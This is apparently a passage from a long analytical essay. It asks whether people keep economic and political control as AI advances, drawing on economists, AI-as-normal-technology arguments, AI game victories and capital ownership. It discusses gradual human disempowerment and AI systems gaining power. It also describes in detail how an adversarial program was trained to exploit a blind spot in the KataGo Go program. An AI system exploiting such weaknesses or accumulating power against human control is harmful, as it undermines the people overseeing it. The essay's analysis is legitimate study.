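Restrepo gives rough figures for the whole economy. All the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and he cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as all those computers. If the computers' total power doubled every year, they would catch up in about 16 to 23 years, and labour's share could then be no more than half. These figures rest on the assumption that replacing a worker takes as much computing as the brain does, but it could take much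 more or much less.

His model implies that people as a group earn at least as much in wages as before. Otherwise, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they do now and produce more than the wages they gave up. This reasoning can fail if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. It also applies only to people as a group, not to each worker. If computing is plentiful and only missing algorithms hold automation back, companies automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it. People whose skills suddenly become replaceable can then lose much of their income, while those whose tasks no algorithm can do yet temporarily earn more.

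Hanson and Restrepo disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about what extra machines produce. Both expect a worker's pay to follow the value of the computing that could replace them. In Restrepo's model, each additional unit of computing produces as much as the last in the long run, so a worker whose labor saves half a unit keeps the same pay as computing grows. Hanson assumes that each machine produces less as their number grows, so the pay of anyone competing with them falls.

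### A job without bargaining power

If all the callers went on strike when the laboratory had ten servers, its output would fall by a third. With 995 servers, it would fall by half a percent. The callers earn the same wages in both cases, but with 995 servers the manager could ignore them.

Restrepo's title refers to this. He observes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but in the economy he describes, people "would not be missed". His model therefore supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people lose leverage once institutions stop depending on them, even though it also predicts higher total wages. People's jobs would not give them influence, though they might keep it in other ways, such as by owning the computers.

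People can also have influence without a job, as families do when they hire an outsider to run their firm but keep the voting shares. Employment figures alone are a poor guide to who has control. A country could have full employment while AI systems decided what its companies built and whom they served.

### Work that people want people to do

A preference for human service could give workers a stronger position than comparative advantage does, because an AI system can't easily undercut someone whom customers value for being human. Susskind gives several reasons for this preference. People may find a hand-tailored suit beautiful partly because a person made it. They enjoy watching people push their limits, so they still follow human chess even though programs play better. They may also want care from someone who feels for them, for example when they are dying.

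Susskind thinks that people often overestimate how much customers want empathy. Many professionals believe that their clients need a personal relationship, yet people readily use tax software in place of an accountant because they want a correct tax return. AI systems can often recognise another person's feelings well, but Susskind sees no progress towards systems that share those feelings. This limit protects only work that customers value for the shared feeling itself.

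Restrepo doubts that much of that work is safe. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and has complete information about its patient, and a medical system that uses vast amounts of computing to treat sick children. Few parents would refuse the better treatment because it lacked a human touch. In his model, a preference for human workers only increases the amount of computing needed to win customers over. Susskind concedes that almost nobody would prefer a human regardless of price, and that tastes may change, so that audiences might one day value music because an AI system wrote it.

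Moral objections to automation may be harder to overcome. Many people think a human being should decide whether to fire a weapon or how long to send someone to prison. Some believe only a person can be responsible for such a decision, and others believe we owe it to people to have a fellow human being judge them. Susskind argues that these objections will last only if they don't depend on results. Anyone who wants a human judge because human judges are more accurate or explain their decisions better will lose that reason once a machine is better in both respects.

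This limit could preserve influence as well as employment, since a judge's job is to make decisions, but only if the judge can overrule the AI system. A judge who approves 200 AI-drafted criminal sentences a day still has a job but lacks the control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. The limit also needs laws to enforce it, because a company that finds automated decisions cheaper has little reason to respect a moral objection that its customers don't share.

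### AI as normal technology

Restrepo and Hanson mostly describe where the economy might end up, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with how it gets there. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually as people and institutions adapted.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Modern people can alter the planet's climate with much the same brains as their distant ancestors because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI systems with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They think few real-world tasks depend as much on fast calculation as chess, where programs far outperform people.

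On this account, people lose control only if AI systems become more capable and then acquire dangerous amounts of power. Writers who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep increasing and want to limit the systems' power. Their notion of power resembles Bales's power-to, and companies and governments can choose how much of it to give an AI system. People who expect competition to cause a loss of control doubt that companies will remain free to make that choice.

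Their economic argument is that a new AI method changes little until companies have turned it into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations have changed how they work. Each of these stages takes time:

- In consequential decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most of the roughly 50 applications that they examined used statistical methods that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
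- Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories first had to change their layout, their management and how they trained workers.
- AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours. Self-driving cars learned in a similar way but took more than two decades, because their mistakes could kill people.

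Narayanan and Kapoor clarify their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that these delays would remain even if AI capabilities advanced rapidly. They don't expect self-improving AI to remove them either, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. They predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025.

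*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that as AI takes over more tasks, people's work will increasingly consist of telling systems what to do and checking that they do it. Factory workers went through a similar change when they moved from making things by hand to monitoring machines. But *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains. It asks what people would use their brains for if AI also took over most of a chief executive's decisions.

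Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. This contradicts the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that companies with strict human oversight will lose to those without it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, was the most successful of four companies. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, four companies are a small sample, and crashes are unusually visible. A regulator could revoke Cruise's licence because the public knew when one of its cars had hit someone. An automated purchasing department that gradually squeezed its suppliers would attract much less attention.

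They also concede that requiring a person to approve every decision would make AI much less useful, so companies that did it would either lose business or start approving decisions without properly checking them. They therefore prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed forces are among the organisations under most pressure to automate.

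Narayanan and Kapoor forecast only the next few decades, and they don't claim that progress will stop after that. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about the pace of change and still expect Restrepo's economy, or the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, to arrive eventually. Slow change would give people longer to prepare, which matters a great deal if their bargaining power is going to shrink. The guide adds that one can accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument, since they have little in common. Similarly, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

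### Better performance

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 varies widely depending on whether it measures how well AI systems perform tasks, how much they contribute to output, or how many decisions they make. Performance has risen fastest. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

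METR says that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. The trend is steep enough to hold despite this. A more serious limitation is that the system fails half the time on tasks of the measured length, so an employer would still need someone to find the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the easiest tasks to score tend to be the least like professional work. GPT-4's high marks in the American bar exam, for example, were little evidence of whether it could practise law.

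A test of less structured work supports this argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. *At a glance*, an index of work by Narayanan, Kapoor and their team, lists the finding under the conclusion that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The two cases show that good engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but they are too few to show how often agents fail.

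Recent evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted about an earlier test. But the result makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

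### A larger share of output

Companies are adopting AI much more slowly than its test results are improving. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to more recent Census figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). At that pace, 80% of firms would use it in about ten years, though adoption of a technology often speeds up before it slows down.

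Large companies have gone further in adopting AI, with little visible effect on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the comparison with electricity, which brought benefits only after factories reorganised. But profits are an imperfect measure of AI's economic role. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with the same AI system, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged even though machines do much more of the work.

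Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In Restrepo's terms, writing code may no longer be the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, make sure it works and find people who want it. Measuring AI's contribution by lines of code would therefore greatly overstate its contribution to what customers receive.

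### Making the decisions

Figures published by Anthropic come closer than adoption rates or profits to showing who decides what a company does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. But in a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" only 26% of its AI research and development in August. An AI system can therefore write most of an organisation's code while people still lead most of the work.

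The 26% is still striking, because the figure for February was under 1%. Christiano and Hendrycks and colleagues expect companies to hand over decisions as AI improves, and Anthropic reports that it has begun to do so within six months. But people still supervised the work that Claude led and could presumably have stopped it. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who was leading, and it has a commercial interest in showing what Claude can do.

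An AI company also faces very few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Its work is almost entirely digital, its employees know the technology unusually well, and it needs no new licence to let Claude run an experiment. Anthropic's figures show how quickly an organisation can let AI take the lead in such conditions. A hospital would first have to reorganise its records, retrain its staff and persuade its regulator and insurers that the system was safe.

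## What victories in games show about power outside them

Machines beat people at games long before they could do much office work, and arguments about AI and power often begin with chess. *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) makes the broadest claim, that a superintelligent AI would exceed human abilities in effectively all the games people play. The paper defines such an AI as a computer system that significantly surpasses people in all or most cognitive abilities, so the claim follows almost directly from the definition. The paper takes no position on whether anyone can build one.

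Taken literally, the claim is false for a few games. Two players who know how to play noughts and crosses will always draw, however intelligent one of them is. The claim is more plausible for games like chess and Go, where a stronger player can nearly always find something a weaker one has missed.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky also says that he can't predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move but can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know which turns the friend will take but can be confident of arriving. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to AI systems that act in the real world in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence. They argue that the smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict its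 steps and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

A reader of the original essay objected that being able to predict a result without predicting the steps has nothing to do with intelligence. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat turns it on whenever the room gets too cold. But that prediction can fail even if the thermostat works perfectly, for example if the heater is small and somebody opens the windows in winter. Predicting the result requires knowing both the system's goal and whether it can overcome the obstacles it will meet.

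In chess, people know a player's goal and how strong the player is. Yudkowsky says he knows Kasparov's goal "within the confines of the chess board", and Kasparov's past results show how strong he is against opponents who start with the same pieces. Nobody knows as much about an AI system that runs a company. Its owner may be wrong about its goals, and its past profits are weak evidence of how it would cope with a new law, a strike or a war.

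### The record from checkers to Diplomacy

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers that no computer would beat him by 1978. He won, although he lost a game in the deciding match, as *Chess and Informatics*, a university talk on computer chess, recounts. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on AI and games, in 1994 the checkers program Chinook became the first program to win a world title against people. Its programmers wrote the formula it used to judge positions and gave it large databases of endgames. In an earlier game against Marion Tinsley, the reigning champion, Chinook made a move that Tinsley immediately said it would regret, and it resigned 26 moves later.

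Later systems needed less human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from random play, knew only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. The best-known systems differ a great deal in how they learned and in the conditions under which they played:

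| System | Game and result | How it learned | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess: beat Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ | Mostly it didn't: engineers and grandmasters tuned its judgment of positions, and special chips searched about 200 million positions a second | Six games; IBM's team could adjust the program between games |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go: beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 | From human games, then by playing against itself | Five games under standard rules |
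| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go: beat a leading program at each | By playing against itself | A separate network for each game; programs as opponents, not people |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player no-limit poker: beat four professionals over 120,000 hands | By playing against itself, with further calculation during each hand | Equal chips at the start of every hand |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player no-limit poker: beat professionals over 10,000 hands | By playing against copies of itself, with some calculation during each hand | Equal chips at the start of every hand; no collusion |
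| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a real-time war game: ranked above 99.8% of rated players | From human games, then in a league of versions of itself | One against one; a human-like view of the map and a cap on the speed of its actions |
| Cicero (2022) | Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and make war: top 10% of those who played more than one game | From human games and messages, combined with planning learned through self-play | 40 anonymous online games with short turns |

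AlphaStar and Cicero played very well but did not show that they could beat the best human players. Their games resemble ordinary life more than chess does, because StarCraft players see only part of the map and all act at once, and Diplomacy players have to persuade one another.

None of these victories gave the winning system any power. IBM received the $700,000 prize for Deep Blue's win, declined Kasparov's request for a rematch and retired the machine. Winning a game adds to a system's power-to or power-over only if people attach money or authority to the result.

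### Hidden pieces and unfamiliar games

Until recently, superhuman play at the board game Stratego seemed beyond AI's reach. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, whereas a player in Texas hold'em poker has one of only 1,326 possible hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presented DeepNash, a system that played as well as human experts. It reached third place on the Gravon games platform, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best human players stayed ahead of it.

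Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that their system, Ataraxos, has overtaken top human players at Stratego. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts cost millions.

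Hidden information makes it harder to say what a good move is. In chess, a player can look for the move that leads to the best position. In Stratego, a player must also consider what a move reveals to the opponent. Someone who only advances strong pieces soon gives away which pieces are strong, so a good player sometimes advances weak ones unpredictably. How often to do this depends on what the opponent expects, which depends on how the player moves every other piece.

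Ataraxos learns to handle this by playing against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and training makes both more likely to repeat choices that led to wins. Sokota and colleagues limit how far each round of training can change the strategy, because otherwise each new strategy may beat the last but lose to an older one. A third network learns to guess the opponent's pieces from the moves so far. During a match, Ataraxos generates many arrangements that fit the evidence, plays out possible moves against each, and favours the moves that do best.

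This approach also works in real-time games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, winning about 74% and 64% of the games.

All these systems were built for particular games, so they reveal little about AI that handles many kinds of problems. Language models are more general. In 2025 Google launched Game Arena, where they compete with one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that every model plays every other model many times. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that two-player poker and Werewolf were joining chess. In Werewolf, players talk to one another to find out which of them are secretly werewolves, so the werewolves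 have to deceive the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess and Werewolf rankings at the time. But the rankings compare models only with other models, so the leaders may not be able to beat a good human player.

People can also mistake a chess engine's strength for a language model's when a system combines the two. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports on Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela. Queen scores 2697 on the Elo scale for chess strength, the level of a strong grandmaster, while the engine network alone scores 2987. Without that network, the language model scores 514, a beginner's rating, and it lost all 32 of its games. Queen's strength at chess therefore comes from the engine network, though much larger language models might do better unaided.

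ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether AI can master a game it has never practised. It challenges AI agents to adapt to new interactive environments as they go, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI score was 0.50% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard software, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

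Astra scored 99.9% with different software, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard software. OpenAI had some reason to object to the standard software. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that similar changes let Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

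Even the lower score is good evidence that AI can win at games it hasn't played millions of times. ARC Prize found that Astra worked out the environments' mechanics and wrote them down as logical rules. It could do this because each environment has consistent rules, whereas a company's competitors may change their behaviour as soon as they notice that someone has worked it out.

### What makes a game easy to learn

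Because a game's rules are fixed, what a program learns in its first game still applies in its millionth. The score determines who won, so no one has to judge. Simulated games take few resources to run, so the program can make an enormous number of mistakes with almost no consequences. If two players have directly opposed interests, the program can also play against itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

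An AI can practice far more in a simulated game than in a real market. The simulator that Straka and colleagues built produces more than 40 million frames a second on a single graphics processor, or about 3.5 trillion a day. A shop that changes its prices every Monday and waits a week for the results can run 52 trials a year, and it loses customers when a trial goes badly. Each trial also takes place at a different time of year, after competitors have changed their own prices.

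Sokota and colleagues conclude that their methods put practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Accuracy is the difficult part. A simulator for wage negotiations would have to predict how union members would vote, what the newspapers would say and whether the government would step in. If its predictions were wrong, an AI system could learn to win by exploiting the simulator's errors and then do badly with a real union.

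AI success in games depends less on players having opposed interests than it once seemed to. The methods behind Ataraxos also produced the best results so far at Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game, and at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third. But these games also have fixed rules, a stated score and a fast simulator.

Stock exchanges and online advertising auctions come close to meeting all these conditions. They have explicit rules, quick results and plenty of data, so victories in games are reasonable evidence that AI will dominate them. Such victories are much weaker evidence about who will be best at running a hospital, where the people in charge disagree about how to measure success and may not learn for years whether a decision was right. Even a trading system that beats every human trader depends on an exchange that can suspend trading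 or change the rules.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Many of these programs aim for an equilibrium strategy, which no player gains by abandoning alone. Matching pennies is about the simplest game that shows what such a strategy is worth. Ann and Ben each put a coin on the table, heads or tails up. If the coins match, Ann wins $1 from Ben, and if they don't, Ben wins $1 from Ann. If Ann shows heads with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*, Ann's average gain in dollars per round is

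(2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1)

If Ann tosses her coin, *p* is one half, so the first bracket is zero and she breaks even on average whatever Ben does. This is her equilibrium strategy. Even if Ben knew she was tossing the coin and had the most capable AI system in the world to advise him, he could not win in the long run.

Breaking even is also the best Ann can do with this strategy. If Ben carelessly shows heads 80% of the time, she could win 60 cents a round by always showing heads, but tossing the coin wins her nothing. Always showing heads is riskier, though, because Ben can switch to tails and take $1 a round from her.

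In poker, it is easier to be both hard to exploit and profitable. Many mistakes, such as paying to stay in with a hopeless hand, lose money even against an opponent who does not try to exploit them. Libratus could therefore aim for an approximate equilibrium and still win heavily against professionals.

That guarantee disappears with more players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each show a coin, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them $1. If all three toss their coins, each breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But if Ben and Cal secretly agree to show the same side each round, chosen at random, Ann will differ from them half the time and pay $2 whenever she does. She then loses an average of $1 a round, whether she keeps tossing her coin or tries another strategy.

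Ann can lose even if nobody conspires against her. The game is in equilibrium if all three players always show heads, or if all three always show tails, because anyone who changed alone would have to pay. If Ann always shows heads while Ben and Cal always show tails, each player is following a strategy from one of these equilibria, but Ann loses $2 every round.

With six players at the table, no calculation could have guaranteed that the poker AI Pluribus would not lose. Its results show that its strategy worked against the professionals it played, under rules that barred them from joining forces. An economy has many more players, and they often form companies, unions, cartels and alliances. People could join forces this way against a stronger AI system, and AI systems could do the same against people.

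Trade differs from all these games because both sides can gain, whereas in chess one player's win is the other's loss. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between makes both better off, by $40 in total. If the seller has a superhuman bargaining agent, the price might be $99, which leaves the buyer with only $1 of the gain. The buyer has been outplayed but is still slightly better off than without the deal, and can always refuse it.

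The buyer's protection depends on how good the alternatives to buying are. If the seller buys every other bicycle in town and then closes the bus service, the buyer might pay $300 for a bicycle that used to be worth $100 to them. A chess engine can't do this because the rules fix what each side can do and what happens to a player who stops playing, but a dominant company can sometimes change both.

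### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Go is a two-player game in which one side's win is the other's loss, so an unbeatable strategy exists in theory. Nobody can calculate it, because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Programs approximate it by playing against themselves, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the approximation can fail badly. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training another program against a fixed copy of it. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

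The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Letting KataGo calculate for longer helped, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined ten million continuations per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

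The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo playing normally. A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

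KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of 400 games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- *More practice with known attacks.* One new attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games by a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, though this worked less well when KataGo searched further. Another used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
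- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds, the defended program could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, still won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. It won only 4% at a greater depth, but the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% at the greatest depth that Tseng and colleagues tried.
- *A different kind of neural network.* They replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, a design that processes images differently, in case the old design was causing the blind spot. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker that used a ring.

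Each defence made attacks harder to carry out, and any one known attack was easy to stop. But the programs did not learn the general idea that a large ring of stones can be in danger, which amateurs pick up easily. The latest version Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so later training may have fixed this weakness.

A program can therefore dominate its game without being reliable in every position. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, has similar gaps. According to a discussion of *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, it can misjudge a fortress, a position where the weaker side has a defence the stronger side cannot break. Its developers have not thought a fix worth the extra complexity, because the problem rarely makes Stockfish lose.

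Such blind spots only partly help people who want to stay in control. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they trained a program to look for one. They could also practise freely against a copy, which the operator of a commercial AI system might not allow. Other people can exploit weaknesses too, and a fraudster might use a blind spot in a company's purchasing system long before the company's managers knew it was there.

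### How far skill can make up for missing pieces

Go players have long given weaker opponents a start of several stones, and chess players can do something similar by removing some of their own pieces. Games like these give a rough idea of how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources. On the Elo scale, a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's can expect to score, on average,

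1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AlphaZero at about 3500 and a typical grandmaster at about 2500. From equal positions, AlphaZero should then score about 99.7%. The post takes a pawn to be worth about 200 points and estimates that losing its queen would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500. The grandmaster would then be the one expected to score 99.7%. By the same reasoning, a handicap worth five pawns, about the value of a rook, should make the game even.

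Actual matches suggest that this calculation is too simple. In 2016 the chess engine Komodo gave small handicaps, such as a pawn, to Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and won one game and drew three. But in 2020, when it started without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon, it lost 5–1. A knight is worth about three pawns, or 600 points on the post's scale, so Komodo should still have been the clear favourite. Developers have since trained versions of Leela to play with missing pieces, and these have beaten strong human players in fast games even without a queen. How much skill it takes to make up for a missing piece seems to depend on whether the engine has practised playing from behind and on how long the human has to think.

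The post's broader point, that superhuman skill cannot overcome every disadvantage, still holds despite these complications. It also applies to AI outside games, because people start with nearly all the land, factories, power stations and armed forces. But while a chess engine that starts without its queen usually has to play on without one, an AI-run company can buy what it lacks, and the owners may be glad to sell. A capable system might also find ways to gain resources that nobody thought to forbid. People's initial advantage is therefore most reassuring against a sudden attack, and least reassuring in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people hand over resources and decisions themselves.

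### Human chess and Go after defeat

Almost thirty years after Deep Blue's victory, people still compete for the world chess championship. On 1 December 2026, Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) reported that Javokhir Sindarov had increased his lead over Gukesh D with a win in 25 moves. Sindarov chose a risky opening to surprise Gukesh, gave up a rook for a less valuable piece on move 13, and won after Gukesh blundered under pressure from the position and the clock. Such surprises work because a human opponent has to find good replies before time runs out.

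New human competitions are also starting. ETV Bharat's *Total Chess World Championship Tour Pilot* (2026) describes an event in Budapest that November in which 24 leading players competed for $650,000. Alireza Firouzja won, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, came 17th. The results were interesting even though a free chess program could have beaten all 24 players.

People also still run the game. They decide how long players have to think, who qualifies and what counts as cheating, and they forbid using an engine during play in ordinary tournaments. Enforcing that ban takes some effort. *Chess and Informatics* describes how accusations of cheating at the 2006 world championship match led its speaker, a computer scientist, to begin studying chess statistically.

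Engines have changed how people play, and professionals now prepare their openings with them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of human decisions rose significantly after such programs appeared. Moves that nobody had played before became more common and were more often good. Because the judge was an AI program, some of the improvement may reflect players copying moves that programs favor. But people can copy a move only after they have seen it, and the increase in new moves suggests that players also became more willing to experiment.

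Not every player benefited from AI's superiority at Go. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and gave it as one of his reasons. He could still have competed against people, but being the best of them no longer meant the same to him. He lost purpose and status, which people can lose even while they keep full control of their institutions.

### Why the stronger player is welcome in a market

Human chess has survived mainly because its audience wants to watch people play. A machine that plays better moves can't replace a contest between two people who might falter under pressure, just as a motorcycle can't replace a marathon runner. Excluding engines therefore costs the organisers nothing and probably protects their income.

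Most customers have no such preference. Someone who sends a parcel wants it to arrive quickly and cheaply, whoever chose the route, so a freight company that excluded AI would lose business. Competition has had a similar effect in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move. Its international federation permits chess engines, and nobody can hope to win the top events without one.

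Chess players can also refuse to play against a machine. Carlsen can ignore Stockfish for the rest of his career without losing his income. Isaksen and colleagues contrast such voluntary play with what they call domination games, such as bullfighting and hunting, in which the weaker party suffers and may have no choice about taking part. If a rival company starts using AI to undercut their employer, workers similarly have no choice about competing with it.

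Human chess is therefore a good guide only to the kinds of work Susskind describes, where customers want a person or people think using a machine is wrong. For the rest of the economy, chess shows that the best player doesn't automatically get to write the rules. The chess federation can exclude engines because it awards the title that players compete for, but a single country that excluded AI from freight could not set the rules for its exporters' foreign competitors.

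## Whether owning capital gives control over it

People who can no longer compete with AI systems might still own the companies that run those systems, just as a country that can't set the rules for its foreign competitors can still own shares in them. These owners would be rentiers, living on income from assets instead of work. They might steer the economy the way a family with a controlling stake steers a firm it no longer manages. Davidson's answer to the loss of wages depends on a similar arrangement.

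The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks owning capital would not keep people in control of it, even in favourable conditions. He supposes that people own all the capital at the start, the change takes decades or longer, and peace and the rule of law hold throughout. He also supposes that some AI systems act for themselves and can keep part of what they earn. He compares humanity in that position with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran the government when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance within one or two centuries.

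### Why owners might lose their share

Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories earned much more than fields, and their owners could build more of them, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who owned whole counties. Millidge expects AI to bring new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems, and owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee owning most of tomorrow's. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect people to keep the capital, but they use housing to illustrate this problem. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City plays no part in producing robots, computers or energy.

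Millidge doubts that owners can buy a little of everything to get around this. Index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, whereas new companies account for much of the growth in an economic upheaval. Some of those new companies need little outside money, just as many early industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of its profits. Trammell and Patel add that private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

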